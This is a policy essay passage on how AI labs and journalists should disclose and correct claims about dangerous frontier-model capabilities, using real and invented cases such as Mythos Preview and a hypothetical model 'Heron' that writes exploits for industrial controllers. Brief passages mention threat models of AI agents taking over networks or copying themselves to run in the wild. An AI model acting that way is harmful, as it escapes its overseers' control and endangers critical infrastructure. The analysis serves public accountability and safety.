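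Confidentiality protects unfixed weaknesses and also encourages a lab to be frank, because competitors can't read its report. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would at least let more officials see them. Arnold and Llerena go further and want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and the public. They point out that outside experts asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face incident, which they could do only because the discussion was public.

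Confidential reporting is least helpful to people who relied on an earlier public claim. Suppose a lab has announced that its model, Heron, can't attack pump controllers, and on January 5, 2027, Heron causes a reportable incident at a water plant in New York. The lab reports the incident to the state on time, by January 8. The lab doesn't have to change its announcement, and other plants may keep relying on it. The state's first summary is due about a year later, and it won't name the lab or the model.

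## Options for labs

The law leaves most decisions about public claims to the labs. A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model has five main options, and it can use several of them in turn. The ratings below are judgments based on past cases, not measurements.

| Option | Help to attackers | Time for defenders | Ease of checking | Ease of correcting | Commercial temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
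| Publish in full | Most | No head start | High, for anyone with the skill | Outsiders find errors fast, but the lab can't take back a recipe | Moderate, because the evidence limits exaggeration |
| Announce publicly, withhold the details | Depends on how new the idea is | Some, though defenders may not know what to fix | Low | Easy to edit the page, hard to reach everyone who saw the headlines | Strongest: wide publicity on little evidence |
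| Tell defenders first | Little, unless someone leaks | Most, for those on the list | Good for recipients, low for everyone else | Easy, because the lab knows whom it told | Moderate, because early access can win customers |
| Tell only governments | Least | Depends on what officials do | Good only for agencies with the right experts | Easy to reach recipients, but the public can't spot errors | Little publicity, but a chance to influence regulation |
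| Announce jointly with an outside evaluator | Same as withholding the details | A few weeks less, unless defenders hear earlier | Good, through the evaluator | Good, because the evaluator can object in public | Weaker, though the lab gains an endorsement |

Announcing an ability while withholding the details is the most tempting option because the lab gets headlines without having to supply evidence. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. The same day, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the head of the company's red team (its in-house attackers) said that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". The first figure was a count of flaws already found, and the second was a prediction. A model might well be able to find more flaws than it has so far, but few readers would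 notice the difference between the two figures. The blog flyingpenguin pointed out that the model's 244-page system card had no count of previously unknown flaws.

When a lab tells some defenders first, only they get extra time to prepare. Anthropic at first required participants in Project Glasswing, its early-access program, to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the company later let them warn others, after critics said the rule could leave smaller organizations exposed. A lab should let participants give such warnings from the first day, as long as they follow normal disclosure practice.

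Labs have made only loose promises to tell governments about serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework half marks for information sharing because of its vague wording. The company wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk. A firmer promise would name the agency and set a deadline.

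In a joint announcement, the evaluator should write its own part and be free to publish a disagreement. The UK's AISI published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, but only after Anthropic's announcement, so the first news reports couldn't include it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends a simpler version for reports on chemical and biological tests, in which the lab gives the sensitive details to an independent body and prints that body's statement in the public report.

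### Which option suits which danger

For a software flaw that someone can patch, the lab should tell the software's developers first and publish in full once users have had time to install the fix. Anthropic normally gives developers 90 days, while OpenAI sets no deadline by default and usually goes public only with the developer's consent. Open-ended timelines are easier on volunteer developers who receive hundreds of reports from AI tools, but deadlines have worked well, so a fixed date with published reasons for any extension seems better.

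A general hacking ability can't be fixed with a patch. The lab should tell defenders and the national cybersecurity agency immediately, then announce the ability jointly with an evaluator within a few weeks. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. That would leave a lab enough time for a two-week outside check.

When a lab can't rule out that its model would help someone make a biological weapon, it should give the full tests to a government agency and an evaluator. The public should get a short joint statement that says the lab has not ruled out the danger and gives the main results, the safeguards and the test that could settle the question, but not the weapon scenarios. Telling only governments would reveal slightly less, but labs have published risk ratings like this since 2025, so attackers would probably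 learn very little from another. If the tests expose a specific weakness, such as a gap in the screening of DNA orders, the lab should first tell the companies that can fix it.

If rivals' models already have the same capability, keeping it secret gains little time. The lab should announce it plainly, name the comparable models and tell defenders which tools they can already use. It should still withhold working exploits for unpatched software. Labs in this position may be tempted to present an ordinary result as a first.

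A lab may not know what its rivals' unreleased models can do, but it has a way to ask. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement that lets members share information about dangerous capabilities. The members in the pilot were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, so a lab could use it to decide when to issue a warning, but not for advertising.

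### What a good statement contains

A good statement answers six questions, preferably on one page that a journalist can read before a deadline:

1. What did the model do, in how many attempts, with which defenses on and with what human help?
2. How did earlier models, existing tools and human experts do on the same task?
3. Who checked the result, what could they see, and could the lab stop them from publishing?
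4. What is the lab withholding, why, and when will it review that decision?
5. What does the lab stand to gain?
6. What finding would make the lab raise, lower or withdraw the claim?

Labs already report some of this information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM checklist. Of the checklist's 23 requirements, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. None of the reports met the other seven, which included a sample question, a full account of how testers got the model's best performance, and the conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong. The reports were published before the checklist. They were also among the most detailed of their time, so other labs were probably doing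 worse.

Small choices in a test's design can hide an improvement in a model's ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one answer, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version that required the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

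A missing comparison can have the same effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The lab also needs to define what it counts. Anthropic does this well on its public dashboard of software flaws, which defines a "candidate" as any crash or suspected flaw that no one has yet checked for false alarms. Without that definition, a reporter could easily print the number of candidates as the number of flaws.

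Anthropic also has a good way of handling information it withholds. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether Mythos Preview might itself act harmfully, explains that the company removed some text to prevent misuse and some to protect commercial information. Anthropic planned to show the removed text to some outside reviewers and ask whether removing it was appropriate.

The same report is much weaker on the sixth question. In the section on observations that could change the assessment, Anthropic wrote only that "many findings" could do so, and named none. A useful answer would be specific enough for an outsider to test, such as "we will weaken this claim if a free scanner finds the same flaw."

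The answer on commercial interests can be short, but it should mention planned sales, a coming share offering or a bill that the lab is lobbying on. Navaie also wants researchers to disclose any access to models, data or computing power that outsiders lack, because outsiders can't repeat a test without that access.

### A correction procedure

Labs have already corrected individual documents well. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic added a dated list of changes before the table of contents. One change narrowed a claim about safety testing to say that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who opens the report will see the correction, but a lab needs a wider procedure to reach people who saw a claim elsewhere.

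The core of the procedure would be a numbered public log. Each milestone claim would get a number on the day the lab makes it, whether in a blog post, an interview or testimony to lawmakers. The entry would give the exact words, the speaker, the evidence, the date of the next review and every later change. The log would also include claims that a model can't do something dangerous. If Anthropic had kept such a log in April, "thousands" and "tens of thousands" would have appeared side by side, and someone would have had to explain the difference.

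A public log also helps outsiders hold the lab to its promises. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its ledger of software flaws, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the company's 90-day deadline without any published details.

Not every error deserves a press release, so the log would sort errors into three grades.

| Grade | Test | Example | First notice within | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
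| Minor | No reader would reach a different conclusion | An updated author list, which Carlini and colleagues recorded in a dated note | 30 days | The log and the original page |
| Substantial | A figure or condition changes, but the main claim stands | A request rate that is far too high | 5 days | The same, plus every channel that carried the claim |
| Major | The main claim becomes stronger, weaker or false | The model can do something the lab said it couldn't | 72 hours | The same, plus direct messages to officials, partners and news outlets |

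Whatever the grade, if people could come to harm by relying on the old claim, the lab would warn them within 24 hours.

The time limit would start when anyone at the lab has good reason to doubt the claim. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines for incident reports lead to premature and unreliable reports if the investigation is expected to be finished by then. To avoid this, the lab would only have to mark the claim "under review" in its first notice, give the reason and set a date for the full answer.

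Equal prominence means that if the chief executive made the claim on social media, the correction comes from the same account. If the claim was at the top of the lab's home page for two days, the correction stays there for two days as well. The lab would write to every journalist and official it briefed, then search for others who repeated the claim and ask them to update their articles or documents. The log would record how many people the lab contacted and how many made the change.

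Upward corrections would follow the same grades, deadlines and rules on prominence. Labs may tell people in a different order, because news that a model is more dangerous can help attackers. Defenders would get the details first, and the public notice would say that the estimate has risen without explaining how the attack works. Labs may also be slower to admit that a model is dangerous than to withdraw an exaggeration, or the reverse, depending on which is better for sales. Each year, a lab should therefore publish the median time it took to make each kind of correction and explain any large gap, such as 3 days for downward corrections and 40 for upward ones.

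The person who runs the log should not work in marketing and should be able to post a correction without an executive's approval. Outsiders need a way to report errors too. Navaie proposes a public channel for errors in safety research, where anyone can file a report and see how the researchers respond. A lab would also need a private channel for reports that contain dangerous details.

Some of this has been standard practice elsewhere for years, and some is untried.

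| Part | Evidence or precedent | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered public log | The CVE catalogue of software flaws; Anthropic's ledger | A log of claims about what models can do |
| Dated record of old and new wording | Anthropic's correction of November 2025 | Doing it for interviews and social media |
| Grades of error | None from AI labs | The three grades |
| Deadlines | Software disclosure; laws on reporting incidents | The particular numbers of days |
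| Same channels, equal prominence | Indirect evidence that many people never see corrections | The rule itself, which nobody has tested on AI claims |
| Direct messages to people who relied on the claim | Some evidence that corrections work after people have seen a claim | Searching for those people and recording the replies |
| Equal treatment of upward corrections | OpenAI's two posts on its model Astra | Publishing the time each kind takes |

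### One announcement, done badly and done better

Suppose that Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, has found a flaw in the software that controls pumps at water plants. The makers have not repaired it yet. A poor announcement might read:

> Heron, our most powerful model yet, can autonomously hack the systems that control the world's drinking water. For safety reasons, we cannot share details. Leading experts call it a turning point. Selected customers will get access in June.

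This version points attackers to water plants before anyone has fixed the flaw, but gives defenders nothing to act on. It also claims too much, without mentioning failed attempts or naming the experts.

A better version, on March 8, would be longer and less exciting:

> **Claim 14 (next review May 30).** Heron wrote one working exploit in 200 attempts against a copy of an industrial control program. We had switched off the password check and told Heron which file to search. With the check on, Heron failed in all 50 attempts, though its true success rate could still be up to about 6%. Our previous model failed in all 200 attempts with the check off, but a difference of one success does not show that Heron is better. A free scanner did not find the flaw. The national AI institute repeated the successful attack and agrees with this description, but did not test Heron against a working plant.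 The institute was free to publish its own view, and we did not pay it. We have told the program's makers and the national cybersecurity agency. We are withholding the program's name and the exploit until users have had 30 days to install a fix, and will review that decision on May 30. We plan to sell access to Heron from June, and this announcement may help sales. We will strengthen this claim if Heron gets past the password check, and weaken it if an existing tool can produce the same exploit.

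The 6% is roughly the highest success rate at which 50 straight failures would not be surprising. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The lab therefore wrote that Heron "failed in all 50 attempts", not that Heron can't get past the check, which the lab hadn't shown.

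On March 26, testers gave Heron better instructions, and it got past the check. The lab told the makers and the agency the next day and published this correction on March 29:

> **Claim 14, raised (grade: major)**
>
> On March 8 we reported that Heron had failed in all 50 attempts with the password check on. With better instructions, it has now succeeded in 6 of 300. Operators should not rely on passwords to protect industrial controllers. They should disconnect controllers from the public internet now. Our earlier figures were accurate, but we had made too few attempts and given poor instructions. We have not repeated the new test with our previous model, so we still do not know whether Heron is better. The institute has repeated two of the six attacks. We are still withholding the program's name and the exploit. We will review this claim again on April 30.

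Six successes in 300 is a rate of 2%. At that rate, 50 attempts would all fail about 36% of the time, so the first result would have been weak evidence of safety even with better instructions. An attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The lab sends the correction to everyone who received the March 8 statement and asks news sites to update their articles. It would have done the same with reassuring news, such as a finding that a free tool could write the same exploit. If it had published the poor version, the lab would have had little to correct, because "can autonomously hack" could describe one success in 200 as well as 200 in 200.

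### Would labs do it?

Only the outside check takes long, because most of the statement comes straight from the test records. Labs will probably still object first to the delay, but if rivals are 180 days behind, a 14-day check uses up about 8% of the lead. Defenders still get the full 180 days if the lab tells them on the first day. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly suggests giving sensitive facts about models that companies use internally to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short delay. The procedure would also slow down executives who want to post about a new result within the hour, but that delay is worthwhile.

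The worry that rivals won't follow is more serious. A careful lab may lose headlines, customers and staff to one that makes bolder claims. Navaie describes this problem for safety research in general and suggests three ways around it:

- Conferences and journals could refuse safety papers that don't meet the standard.
- Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute important claims.
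- Regulators and government buyers could require the same evidence from every company.

Conferences have little influence over announcements, since labs publish those on their own websites. Government purchasing looks more promising, because a lab that wants a contract would have to keep a log whether or not its rivals do. In the meantime, a lab can act alone on the steps that take almost no effort, such as reporting the number of attempts and keeping the old wording of a claim visible.

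Company lawyers will reasonably object that candor invites lawsuits. A public log, for example, would give anyone suing the lab a list of its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear penalties or liability. O'Brien and colleagues expect vague rules to make companies report too much if they fear liability for silence, and too little if they doubt that the law protects their reports.

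But hiding a mistake has legal risks too, especially for a listed company. Precise claims also give the lab less to correct, as the March 8 statement shows. Lawmakers could help by preventing plaintiffs from using a quick correction as proof that the original claim was reckless. This protection should not cover a lab that knew of the error and waited to correct it. American courts already apply a similar rule to accidents. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, an injured person generally can't use the change to prove negligence.

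Lawyers might also respond by changing every claim to "we cannot rule it out". The sixth question limits this, because the lab would still have to name a result that would rule out the danger.

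## Options for journalists

Most people hear about a lab's announcement through the news, so the lab's careful wording helps them only if journalists keep it. Nobody seems to have measured how often journalists do so for claims about dangerous AI, but researchers have studied the same problem in health news for more than a decade.

### Where exaggeration enters

*Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

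| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that did so after an exaggerated release | News stories that did so after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people drawn from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For claims about causes, these rates imply that about 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. Journalists may have introduced the exaggeration in the rest. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually approve their university's releases. Exaggerated releases were not significantly more likely to get into the news, so universities gained little from them.

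The study can't prove that the releases caused the errors, since a confusing paper could mislead a press officer and a reporter separately. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. It found the same strong links for causal claims and animal research, but none for advice. It also cites a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to be covered, so exaggeration may sometimes help a release get into the news.

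In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the link with a randomized trial of 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. Before each release went out, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, a caveat about cause and effect, both, or neither, and the press office could refuse. The researchers then examined 2,257 news items.

News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the release had been assigned better wording, and 52% when it hadn't. The effect is small partly because many of the other releases were already careful. When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison isn't randomized. Accurate wording didn't reduce coverage, as 55% of releases got into the news either way. Only 20% of news items included a caveat when the release did, and almost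 none did otherwise. A lab should therefore put "once in 200 attempts" in its main claim, because news stories will probably omit a caveat further down.

AI news, like health news, depends on announcements. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of AI articles in six UK outlets were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reviewed this and other research and concluded that reporters often take claims at face value. Most of that research predates the chatbot boom and found a positive tone, but *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage leans strongly toward caution. Reporters could now be repeating frightening claims as uncritically as they once repeated positive ones.

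A health reporter can compare a press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but an AI reporter usually has only the lab's own system card. Although the card can't reveal a mistake in the lab's tests, it is still worth reading because it can show that a blog post is exaggerated, as with the 181 Firefox exploits that mostly used the same two bugs.

### Report, hold, accept an embargo or decline

A reporter who receives a milestone claim has four main choices. An embargo is an agreement to see material early in exchange for not publishing it before a set time.

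| Choice | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Report at once, attributed to the lab | Low, though readers may not know how seriously to take it | High, because the error spreads and the correction may not catch up |
| Hold for an independent check | Readers lose days in which they could have protected themselves | Low, though rivals may spread the error anyway |
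| Accept an embargo for access | The lab picks the date and the reporters, and a warning may wait for a product launch | Very high if every outlet publishes the same error at the same hour |
| Decline to cover it | High if readers needed the warning | Almost none, except that readers who saw the claim elsewhere don't get a rebuttal |

The usual compromise is to attribute claims to their sources, but the caution this adds can quickly be lost when other outlets retell the story. On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources. About five hours later, Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). The words "horror" and "terrified" appeared only in the second headline. Two dozen sources are good evidence of what employees fear, but much weaker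 evidence of what the models can do, which outsiders can't test.

A reporter can strengthen a same-day story with comments from outside experts, who can identify what is missing from a claim even though they can't verify it that quickly. When OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns in September 2026, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* gave journalists quotes from several academics. One of them, Andrea Baronchelli, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

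Newport's advice to discount unverified claims would usually mean holding the story. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what readers could do with the news. If p is the chance that the claim is true, L the harm from a late warning and F the harm from a false story, a reporter should publish at once when pL > (1 − p)F. If the claim concerns a flaw that readers can fix today, and a late warning would do five times as much harm as a false story, publishing at once is better when the claim has more than a 1 in 6 chance of being true. If readers can do nothing about the danger, and a false story would do five times as much harm as a late warning, the chance must exceed 5 in 6. Clear attribution lowers F, but only for people who read past the headline.

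Embargoes can improve a story by giving the reporter time to read a 200-page system card, but they work badly when the reporter can't show the card to anyone. OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full GPT-2 model before it published the research in 2019, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Reporters should accept an embargo only if they can consult experts of their own choosing in confidence. The lab should have no say over the text, and the embargo should end if the news gets out another way, as news of Mythos Preview did in March, when Fortune reported the leak (Oreskovic, 2026).

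Declining to cover a claim is best when it has no evidence and doesn't affect any decision readers have to make. It is riskier when specialists are merely unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that many academics thought the media shouldn't cover GPT-2 because it was nothing special. But when a story is already everywhere, careful reporters who skip it leave the public with only careless coverage.

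### Questions for labs and their critics

Five questions catch most of the errors that have shrunk past claims, and a reporter can ask all of them in one phone call.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Out of how many attempts? | One lucky success presented as a reliable ability |
| Compared with what? | An old ability, or one that a free tool also has, presented as new |
| With what hints, and with which defenses switched off? | Human help or an easy test counted as the model's skill |
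| Checked by whom, and what could they see? | A lab's own grading presented as outside confirmation |
| Who profits? | A commercial or political interest that readers don't know about |

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Journalists can't tell from the answer whether a claim is true, but it is a good reason to press harder on the other four questions.

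Journalists need to ask a different question about forecasts, because nobody has attempted anything yet. They can ask what steps would lead to the predicted event. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape the police. A reporter could have put those three questions to Anthropic before publishing the forecast.

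Critics' claims deserve the same scrutiny. For example, when Marcus argued that, "in a simplified preparation", freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, a reporter could have asked what hints those models were given.

Johnson also quotes Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because the models need machines that are found almost only in data centers. That is a strong argument against a model hiding on home computers, but it doesn't rule out a copy running in somebody else's data center, so "zero" is also an overstatement.

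### What to leave out

A news story reaches far more people than a system card, so repeating a dangerous detail can do harm even if the lab has already published it. Reporters should leave out working exploits, the names of products that haven't been fixed, the steps for making a weapon, and directions for finding a tool that lacks safeguards. They can test a detail by asking whether a reader would decide anything differently without it. Someone who runs a water plant may well need the name of a faulty controller, but can get it from the manufacturer or the national cybersecurity agency. A reporter who learned the name from a leak should make sure, before publishing, that both the manufacturer and the agency know about the fault.

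Labs may also call a detail dangerous because it is embarrassing. A reporter should therefore get a second opinion from an expert outside the company, and tell readers what kind of information is missing and why. The story should nearly always include the number of attempts, the failures and any defenses that were switched off.

### Two security stories under challenge

On January 13, 2017, the Guardian reported that the messaging service WhatsApp had a "backdoor", a deliberate secret way for others to read private messages. Its source, a researcher at Berkeley, had correctly found that if a recipient changed phones, WhatsApp could re-send waiting messages without first asking the sender to approve the new phone. Most experts considered this a reasonable trade of some security for reliability. Signal, whose encryption WhatsApp uses, replied the same day with *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'*.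 The post complained that the newspaper had not asked Signal for comment and had mostly quoted advocacy groups, who seemed to have been told that the backdoor existed.

In a review published in June, five months after the story, the Guardian's readers' editor, Paul Chadwick, found that the newspaper had withdrawn the word within eight hours but left in passages that depended on it, including warnings about threats to freedom. He also found that it had responded too weakly to an open letter from 72 experts. *Guardian Readers' Editor says mistakes in WhatsApp security article* (Mayhew, 2017) reports that Chadwick confirmed that a Turkish official had used the article to discourage people from using WhatsApp, and that it had confused some activists who were switching to WhatsApp from a less secure service. Chadwick couldn't tell how common this was.

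Chadwick rejected calls to retract the story, partly because it would be odd for such a disputed article to vanish. The Guardian instead revised it and put a prominent note at the top, as Business Insider's *'Wrong to report'* describes. The correction was good but came far too late, and it couldn't fix other outlets' articles. Samuelson (2017) had repeated the claim for Fortune on the first morning under the headline *WhatsApp Apparently Has a Dangerous Backdoor*, which is still on the page.

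In October 2018 Bloomberg reported in "The Big Hack" that Chinese agents had hidden grain-sized spy chips on circuit boards made by Supermicro and used them to get into Apple, Amazon and other US companies. The companies denied it. Joe Fitzpatrick, an expert quoted by name in the story, said the scenario "didn't make sense" and closely matched a hypothetical attack he had described to the reporter (Fortune, 2018). In December Supermicro said an audit had found no tampering, and Bloomberg declined to comment (Fortune, 2018).

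TechBeacon's *Bloomberg spy chip* quotes Bloomberg's defense that its reporters had worked for more than a year, conducted over 100 interviews and had 17 sources. If several of the 17 had heard about the chips from the same investigation, they amount to one source. The security scholar Thomas Rid objected that an operation of this kind should leave hard evidence, so somebody should be able to produce a chip.

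In 2021 Bloomberg published a sequel, which said the first story had captured only part of a larger chain of events. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, noted that the sequel added nothing about the alleged break-ins at Apple and Amazon and didn't link to the original. Bloomberg had never retracted that story, and no chip had turned up in public. Daring Fireball's *Let's Check in on Supermicro, the Target of Bloomberg's 'The Big Hack'* (2023), by a blogger hostile to the story, reported that no chip had appeared after five years. Secret investigations might explain the lack of public evidence, so the story isn't disproved. But an outlet that stands by a disputed claim can still put the denials and its own expert's objection at the top of the page, which would have left Bloomberg's readers better informed.

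### Correcting a story about AI

An editor has to correct the headline too, because many people read nothing else. An article may have several headlines. Mills's story was headed "models too powerful to ever release" on the page, while its title for search engines and social media said that employees "fear" the models are too unsafe to release. An editor who fixes only the visible headline leaves the others uncorrected. The editor also needs to search the text for conclusions that relied on the error, which the Guardian failed to do.

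The note should give the date, the old wording and the new. Suppose a newspaper covered the March 8 statement about Heron, the invented model, and then learned of the lab's correction:

> **AI model can get past password check on industrial software, lab now says**
>
> *Updated March 29. Our headline of March 8 was "AI fails to beat password check on industrial software". The lab had reported 50 failures in 50 attempts. It now reports 6 successes in 300, after giving the model better instructions. Operators should disconnect controllers from the public internet.*

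The newspaper made no mistake on March 8, so "updated" is a fairer label than "corrected". The notice should still be as prominent as a correction, because an operator may be relying on the old headline. The newspaper should publish it in every account and newsletter that carried the first story, and notify outlets that rewrote the story.

Large claims also need a second look even when nobody has complained. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor interviewed in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, says AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting because reporters have usually moved on by the time anyone knows whether a product worked. An editor can schedule a review on the day a story runs. A 90-day review of the first Mythos stories would have fallen on July 6, 2026, in time to include the harder tests released in May. Biology stories, including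 reassuring ones, need another review after 18 months because the evidence can take longer to arrive. The reanalysis that made AI look more helpful to laboratory novices came out more than a year after the trial.
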